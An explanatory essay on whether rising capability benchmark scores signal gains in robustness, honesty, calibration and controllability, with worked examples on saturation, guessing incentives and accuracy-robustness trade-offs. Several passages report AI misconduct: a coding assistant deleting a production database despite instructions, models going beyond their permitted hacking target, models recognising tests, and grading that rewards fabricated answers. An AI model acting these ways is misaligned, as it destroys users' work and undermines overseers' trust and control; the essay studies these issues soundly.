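# Whether Benchmark Progress in Machine Learning Indicates Progress on Safety-Relevant Properties

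## Benchmark scores and safety-relevant properties

Machine learning researchers judge progress mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Most well-known benchmarks measure capability, meaning what a model can do, such as answer exam questions correctly or complete programming tasks. Whether a model causes harm also depends on other properties, such as whether it answers honestly and whether it stops when a user tells it to. Capability scores have risen very fast, but people disagree about how much these other properties have improved with them, partly because they use the same words for different questions.

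### How researchers measure progress

Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. By this definition, a test becomes a benchmark only once enough people report scores on it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts nearly the same definition and adds that developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development to check its progress often and with few resources. Benchmark scores therefore guide development as well as recording its results.

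MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, is the standard example of a single test. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. GPQA, from 2023, uses the same format but has much harder, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their writers meant them to be difficult even for a clever outsider with a search engine. A selected subset, GPQA Diamond, no longer separates the leading models well. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six models from three companies that score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. Researchers call such a test saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

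FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each condensing a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. A model can reason at length and run Python code, and must then submit a short program that returns the answer. Epoch's rules, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, give one point for a right answer and none otherwise.

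When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on July 11, 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) put it at 6.3%, which would be three of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro then solved six (13%), and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in OpenAI's own run. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

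The early and late scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the test, which corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI found little evidence that this access helped OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither issue comes close to explaining the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

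A benchmark score can depend heavily on how testers run the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it when OpenAI used its own harness, the software that gives a model its task and manages its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports 62.7% for the same model with the standard harness. Once models saturate a test, researchers write a harder one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the four other AI systems they tried solved none.

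A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their results, and some leaderboards need no answer key. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, Chatbot Arena, where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. These ratings measure what users like, which is related to accuracy and safety but distinct from both.

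Because single tests saturate, comparing models over several years takes an index that combines many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that each score follows a simple formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 known scores, fixing the common-sense test WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1 to set the scale.

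In the fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a harder test, with difficulty 2.1 and the same slope, it predicts 38% and 63%. The same increase in capability raises the predicted score by ten points on one test and twenty-five on the other, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that rests on the size of a gain on a single benchmark.

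Epoch AI continuously updates its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can change when results for other models are added, and that developers may tune their models to particular benchmarks.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill, and Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption behind it is strictly false. They keep it because it is simple and works tolerably well. Their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software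 engineering. Leading the index also does not mean that a model is competent at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Safety-relevant properties

A safety-relevant property is one that bears on whether a model causes harm. Robustness, honesty and controllability are the main ones here.

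A model is robust if it keeps to its intended behaviour when its inputs change. Inputs may change naturally, which researchers call distribution shift. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". An attacker may also change inputs on purpose. A model lacks adversarial robustness if adding a string of odd characters to the end of a forbidden request gets it to comply.

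A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it believes. Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they infer them from the answers it gives when nothing pushes it to lie. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" when its instructions reward misleading the user, it is dishonest. If it answers "Sydney" in both cases, it is honest but untruthful. Learning more facts makes a model more truthful almost automatically, but it is much less clear that it makes the model more honest.

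A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

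Controllability is the degree to which a model follows instructions, stays within limits, and accepts being corrected or stopped. Replit's coding assistant lacked it when it deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite this incident among those that motivate their work.

They argue that a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one reliable within its limits, and they design their measures to reflect this. Their robustness score is a model's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. If rephrased requests lower one model's success rate from 90% to 72% and another's from 50% to 45%, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.9. The weaker model therefore counts as more robust, although it still fails far more often. The plain success rate after rephrasing may well be the better guide for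 choosing which model to deploy, but the ratio is better for finding out whether robustness is anything beyond capability. Much of the disagreement about whether "robustness is improving" arises because people have different measures in mind.

### Capability and propensity

Tests can measure a model's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries, or its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's announcement reports both kinds of measurement. ExploitBench measures a capability, turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test measured a propensity by giving the models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recording whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6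 Astra never did. On these tests, the newer model was more capable of doing damage but less prone to exceed its permission.

A model can also become less prone to guessing without gaining much factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on a test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. The hallucination rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have answered "I don't know".

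Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. A good result on a capability test is hard to fake because the model has to produce the right answer. But a model may do well on a propensity test only because it was too weak to misbehave. For example, leaving a computer alone is not evidence of good propensities if the model could not have broken into it. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

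### What "indicates" can mean

The claim that benchmark progress indicates safety progress has three readings, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

On the weakest reading, the claim that benchmark progress indicates safety progress means only that models with higher benchmark scores also tend to be safer. Researchers can check this by measuring both benchmark performance and safety in many existing models. They need safety tests with construct validity, meaning that the tests measure the property they are named after. A test of honesty, for example, must distinguish lying from ignorance.

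A stronger reading is that raising the benchmark score makes a model safer. Correlations across existing models cannot show whether this is true, because the companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Comparing a company's successive releases has the same problem, since a new release usually changes size, data and safety training at once. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers vary one thing, such as a model's size or its reasoning time, and hold the rest fixed. Even then, the finding applies to that way of raising the score and may not hold for others. Theory can help by showing whether a link is necessary or only possible.

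The third reading concerns net risk. It holds that safety rises enough to offset the extra harm that a more capable model could do. Ren and colleagues observe that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. Following engineering practice, Rabanser and colleagues treat risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. By this measure, risk can rise even as violations become rarer. Suppose an old model oversteps its limits in 4% of tasks and does one unit of damage each time, so the expected damage is 0.04 units per task. If a new model oversteps in only 1% of tasks but does ten units of damage each time, because people trust it with more, the expected damage is 0.10 units per task, or 2.5 times as much.

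Assessing net risk requires records of real incidents, tests of what a model could do if misused, and some idea of how widely people use it and under what safeguards. No correlation or laboratory experiment is enough alone. GPT-6 Astra's net risk, for example, is difficult to assess because OpenAI reported fewer oversteps, but also hacking ability that met the company's "Critical" threshold and written reasoning that was harder to monitor than the previous model's.

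### Rank correlation and differential progress

Most studies of association report a rank correlation, Spearman's measure of whether two scores put the same models in the same order. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). Take five invented models:

| Model | Capability score | Robustness score | Capability rank | Robustness rank | Difference in rank, squared |
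|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 62 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 4. For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is high, but with only five models, randomly ordered robustness scores would give a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen. The correlation also depends only on the order of the models, not on how robust they are. If every robustness score were divided by ten, all five models would be very fragile, but the correlation would still be 0.8.

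Ren and colleagues define capabilities correlation as the rank correlation between a safety score and a summary score of general capability. The summary score is the weighted combination of results from a dozen capability benchmarks that varies most across models.

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related after researchers subtract from each the part that a third quantity predicts. For example, if larger models are both more knowledgeable and more robust, a partial correlation that controls for size shows whether, among models of similar size, the more knowledgeable ones also tend to be more robust.

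Differential safety progress is calculated by the same kind of subtraction. It is improvement in a safety property beyond what gains in general capability would bring anyway. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capability index goes with one extra point on a safety test. If a new model gains ten points on the index and fifteen on the safety test, ten of the fifteen are expected from the capability gain, and the other five are differential progress. Presenting all fifteen as the result of safety research would be safetywashing, Ren and colleagues' word for passing off a capability gain as a safety gain. The ten points may still be worth having if the test measures something that matters, but they are not evidence that the safety research worked. A rank correlation is not enough for this calculation, because it reflects only how the two scores order the models, not how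 many safety points go with each point of capability.

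## Theory: why higher accuracy might or might not bring safety

### The case for a link

There is good theoretical reason to expect safety to improve as accuracy does, because a model can't follow an instruction or a norm that it doesn't understand. A model that misreads "work only on the test database" may damage the real one even if it has no tendency to disobey. The chance that a model follows an instruction is the chance that it understands the instruction times the chance that it acts on it once understood. A more capable model understands more instructions, so it is also more controllable unless it becomes less likely to act on the ones it understands.

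Accuracy also sets a ceiling on robustness. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and its robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right whatever an attacker does to them within some limit. The attacker can always do nothing, so robust accuracy is never higher than ordinary accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has to become more accurate before its robust accuracy can reach 90%.

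Another argument is that high scores reflect good representations, the internal features that a model computes from its input. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on a picture of a cow on a beach, while a model that has learned the shape of a cow probably won't. Such shortcuts are rarely enough for high scores on many varied tasks, so a model that achieves them has probably learned features that also hold outside the tests.

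More capability can remove a whole class of false statements without anyone having to make the model more honest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spells the word out and finds one D.

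Training for prediction even produces a weak form of calibration as a by-product, as Kalai and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the text that actually follows. If the model gives the texts it rates as likely more total probability than their share of the training data, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. When the loss is at a minimum, no such rescaling helps, so the total probability matches that share. This calibration concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, not the confidence that it later states to a user.

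### Accuracy from fragile features

The argument from representations depends on the features that raise accuracy still working when inputs change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which they do not. A classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from d + 1 numbers. One is a reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

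For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y but a standard deviation of only 0.01, because averaging d independent numbers divides the standard deviation by √d. The average therefore has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely mostly on the weak features.

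Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. The attacker pushes each weak feature towards the wrong label, which changes its mean to −0.03y, and their average now gives the right label about 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every accurate classifier for the task, however it works. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

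robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The reason is that attacked inputs look like a rare kind of normal input. Without an attack, the reliable feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the weak features conflict with it. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases can err in at most a fifth of these conflicts, so it must usually follow the weak features. An attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label. In the 95% of cases where the reliable feature is right, the input now looks exactly like one of the conflicts, so the classifier usually follows the weak features and gets the label wrong. It is right in at most a fifth of these cases, or 19% of all cases. In the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong label, and no way of distributing the 1%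 of errors raises total accuracy under attack above 19%.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both accuracy and robustness. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robustness by at least 76 points, but a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show just the improvement. The trade-off is inherent in the task, so more data doesn't help. A developer can get the robust classifier by training on attacked inputs, but its benchmark score will be lower.

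Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of real images are separated, unlike the labels in the artificial task, where the same numbers can come from either label. They measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in robustness experiments on CIFAR-10 usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. The gap is smaller in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but it is still three times the size of the usual attack once three faulty images are removed.

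A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the gap between classes is more than twice the distance an attack can move an input. One such classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. An attacked CIFAR-10 image lies at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in image classification.

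A good classifier can exist even if nobody can train it. The nearest-member rule requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, including those nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks people actually train still lose accuracy when they gain robustness. They attribute this to the training methods, which produce networks much more robust on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

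Yang and colleagues make the more convincing argument, that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inevitable for images. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that leading models might rely on fragile features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. Their point matters more for judging benchmark progress, because a correct answer counts the same whether it relies on fragile or sturdy features. Neither theorem applies directly to language models, whose attackers reword requests instead of slightly changing pixels.

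### Underspecification

In the artificial task, accuracy conflicts with robustness. Perhaps more often, accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that will behave well from one that won't. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but developers keep them back for testing. Which of these models a developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that start the training.

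Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Suppose one forecaster estimates β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another estimates β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well, so no amount of accuracy on those data can show which forecaster is right. But at the peak, the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts less than 5%.

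D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real genetic data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. The predictors were trained on mostly British patients and did about equally well on other British patients. Their performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. Choosing the predictor that did best on British patients would have been little better than choosing one at random for use on the other patients.

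This correlation may be low because all 1,000 predictors had nearly the same British score, which left little variation in accuracy for the second result to correlate with. Accuracy could barely predict robustness among models that all score 90%, but predict it well when scores range from 50% to 90%. Underspecification is therefore a stronger objection to choosing between models with similar leaderboard scores than to the claim that large gains in accuracy bring some robustness.

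The problem also occurs in complex models. D'Amour and colleagues retrained neural networks for images, language and medical records, changing only details such as the random starting point, and then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test misses. They found signs of underspecification in every application. When a task is underspecified, a better model is available at the same score. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut predicts the right answer in the training data, so that a model would score lower without it. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, which did predict cancer in the training data.

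If good and bad models score equally, developers can select the good ones without losing accuracy, provided that they test for the behaviour they want. Epidemiologists similarly use data on individual patients to determine D. Broader benchmarks also help, because fewer models can pass them all while behaving badly elsewhere. But the tests have to cover the relevant behaviour, and exam scores may be unrelated to whether a model resists being switched off. D'Amour and colleagues studied predictors, not agents with such tendencies, so applying their argument to propensities is an extrapolation, though I know of no reason why exam scores should constrain propensities more than accuracy constrains the behaviour of predictors.

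### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Prediction training may leave a model with fairly accurate estimates of what is likely, but developers then train it further and choose between versions by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better for the score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

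A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is:

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

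Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Model B abstains on 30, while Model A guesses on those 30 and gets 2 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| B | 58 | 12 | 30 | 58% | 58 − 3 × 12 = +22 |

A has the higher accuracy, but B has a much higher penalised score. A gains 2 points from its guesses but makes 28 more errors than B, so B scores higher with any penalty above 1/14 of a point per error.

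Two of OpenAI's models showed a very similar pattern on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and did not answer the rest. By accuracy, the newer model looks worse. But when the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often rather than knowing more.

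Grading by accuracy can also lead developers to reject a method that reduces wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero, where they adapted it to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

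Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that language models make things up because of their architecture rather than their incentives. They say a transformer, the type of network these models use, only continues patterns in text and doesn't internally represent what it does and doesn't know. In their view, it can't tell when to abstain, whatever the reward, and only an external fact-checker can stop it from making things up.

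Training experiments are evidence against the strong form of this claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full credit both for correct answers and for admitting uncertainty. After training with this reward, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test, mostly ones it would otherwise have answered wrongly, and kept its original accuracy. It could not have abstained so selectively without some usable signal of what it didn't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

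Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, though, that rewards can't supply missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues themselves prove that pretraining alone leaves errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. The comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini partly separates them, but it covers only one pair of models.

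A more accurate model can also be better at abstaining when it lacks the answer, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee this. According to OpenAI's summary, recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

### Goodhart's law

The guessing problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen even if developers don't train on a benchmark directly. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores whenever they use them to choose data, architectures or algorithms.

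In the mildest form of the effect, a higher score still indicates an improvement but overstates its size. Suppose that a score is the sum of a property that people care about and an unrelated part, such as willingness to guess, and that the two vary independently across versions of a model, each with a normal distribution. If they have the same standard deviation, a version that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points better in the property. If the unrelated part has twice the standard deviation, the expected advantage is only 2 points. The expected overstatement grows with the score, so it is largest for the version that scores highest.

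The problem gets worse when raising the part of a score unrelated to a safety property damages that property. Model B could gain two points of accuracy by guessing like model A, but it would give 28 more false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same danger in training on human or automated judgements. If the judges prefer long and confident answers to accurate ones, the model shifts towards detailed fabrication, which raises its ratings while making it less truthful.

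Goodhart's law is only a rule of thumb, and some measures remain informative even when developers optimize heavily for them. A model can hardly saturate FrontierMath Tier 4 without being very good at mathematics, however hard its developers aimed at a high score. The law is a bigger problem for inferences from a benchmark to something that the benchmark never measured. Accuracy and admitting ignorance might be correlated among models that nobody had tuned for either, but stop being correlated once companies compete on accuracy. A correlation from one period is therefore weak evidence about the next if developers' incentives have changed.

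### Knowing a norm and acting on it

The argument from understanding also has a weak point. Following an instruction requires both understanding it and acting on it, and benchmarks mostly test understanding. Suppose a model understands 80% of its instructions and acts on 90% of those, so it follows 72% overall. If its successor understands 99% but acts on only 70% of those, it follows about 69%. A comprehension test would show a large improvement even though the successor is slightly less controllable.

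Models sometimes fail to follow instructions that they seem to understand. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The instruction uses easy words, and the model could presumably have explained what "if you know" means.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this more systematically on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The instructions stated the scoring rule and the confidence below which the model should abstain. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the abstention rate at a threshold of 75% rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased abstention, instead reduced it by less than one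 percentage point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold, although the 91% rate alone would have made them look very cautious and compliant with the rule.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

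It is less clear that the models understood the rule and failed to act on it. Models this small may not have grasped what the rule required, in which case they lacked capability and stronger models should do better. There is some evidence for this in the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested, which generally abstained more as the threshold rose. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four made so many errors that they would have scored higher by never answering. Greater capability seems to have made models somewhat responsive to the rule, but not enough to follow it well.

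### What theory can settle

Theory can show that something is possible and how it would come about. One artificial task disproves the claim that higher accuracy always brings robustness, and a construction for well-separated images disproves the claim that the two must conflict, but neither result shows how common either case is. The figure of 19% depends on setting p to 0.95, and nobody knows what the corresponding number would be for a language model, or whether there is one. The guessing argument likewise shows which way accuracy grading pushes models, but how far they move depends on what else their developers reward and can only be found by measuring it.

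## Correlations across image classifiers

The longest record of such measurements comes from image classifiers. Researchers test many models on ordinary data and again on changed data, then check whether the same models do best on both. Most of the main studies appeared between 2019 and 2022. The models they tested are small by today's standards, so the results don't describe current systems.

### Retesting ImageNet

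ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years accuracy on its 1,000-category test was a leading measure of progress in computer vision. By 2019, developers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so high scores might have reflected a good fit to those images rather than skill at recognising objects.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website as the original images, uploaded in a similar period, and asked online workers to pick out those that showed each category. They then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones.

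Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed: that model dropped to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, from 2012, stayed 64th. A straight line describes the relation well, with both accuracies in per cent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models' gains had come mainly from quirks of the old test images, those gains should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

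The size of the drop depended heavily on how they chose the photographs. When they used the ten images in each category that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, instead of 11.8 points lower. The 14-point difference between these two sets, whose labels they had checked, is about as large as the range of accuracy among the convolutional networks (then the standard type for images) that came after AlexNet. The original test is therefore a good guide to how classifiers will rank on new photographs but a poor guide to how accurate they will be.

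Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the ranking could survive, much like the formula behind the capability index of Ho and colleagues. Suppose that each classifier has a skill s, and that the difficulty of the images in a test follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, then accuracy on the whole test is:

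accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

Suppose v is 3 for both tests, so that the square root is 2, and the mean difficulty rises from 0 on the old test to 1 on the new one. The accuracy of a classifier with skill 2 falls from 84.1% to 69.1%, while that of a classifier with skill 4 falls from 97.7% to 93.3%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. A small drop therefore does not prove special robustness, because ordinary skill can produce it.

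### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilding a test changes the data very little. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. It plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on changed data, after applying the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to both to make the relation closer to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on the changed data that a straight line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

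| Ordinary test | Changed test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
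| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from neural networks to much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbour. Even so, most of these fits are unusually close for machine learning.

Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training length and the number of training images. Each change moved models along the line but not off it. For example, a network trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 was less accurate on both the original and the new images, but still fell on the line. Because these were controlled experiments, they show that higher accuracy brought better performance on changed data, at least when it was raised in these ways.

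### Effective robustness

If accuracy on changed data rises with ordinary accuracy anyway, a new method can look as if it improves robustness when it only improves accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − accuracy that the trend predicts

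Researchers fit the trend to standard models and use it to predict each model's result from its ordinary accuracy. They then subtract the prediction from the actual result, which is the same kind of subtraction as in differential safety progress.

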